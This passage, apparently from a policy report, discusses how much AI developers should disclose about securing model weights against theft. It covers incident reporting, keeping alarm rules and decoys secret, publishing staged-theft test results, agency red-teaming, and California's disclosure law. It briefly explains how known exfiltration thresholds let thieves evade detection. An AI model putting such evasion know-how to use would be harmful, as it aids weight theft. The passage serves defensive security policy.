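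Fast reports can still shorten other intrusions, as the State Department's call to Microsoft did. If one AI developer reports a theft within days and the authorities share the technical details, another developer targeted by the same group may detect the intrusion before the group reaches the weights.

### How much security detail to publish

RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly share some information about their defences. But it argues that security shouldn't be left entirely to a company's own team when a failure could harm the public. If it were, one team's unusual view of the risk could affect far more people than the company's shareholders. Governments also can't discuss that risk with the company unless both understand what its security measures achieve.

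The case for secrecy is strongest for the details of detection. If a company discloses that a server raises an alarm when it sends 40 GB in a day, a thief can stay below that limit. RAND recommends treating important details of the weight security system as sensitive from SL4 upwards, and hiding the location of decoys even from most employees.

Keeping alarm rules secret protects less against a state group that is already inside the network. CISA's red team read the security staff's emails at one organisation, and a real group could learn the rules in the same way. Disclosure also does not always help attackers, as the decoy experiment showed with participants who were warned about decoys.

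Companies can publish test results more safely than detection rules. For example, after staging thefts of a dummy checkpoint, a company could report that staff recognised seven of ten attempts before the file had left, with a median time to recognition of nine hours. An attacker would learn roughly how good the defenders are, but not which sensors detected the attempts. A very bad result might invite attacks, so the company could fix the faults before publishing. CISA already protects organisations by leaving their names out of its reports, although that would work less well in an industry with only a few leading companies.

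Unless someone independent runs the test, readers have only the company's word for the result. The SL5 draft currently lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but lists whether this gives meaningful assurance as an open question. IFP proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished exploits, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. These agencies could imitate a top state attacker better than any commercial firm. However, they would also be the least likely to publish how they got in, and a foreign customer might not want them inside the company.

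California's law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights, but lets them remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed, give their reasons, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could comply without publishing any figures on how quickly it detects intruders.
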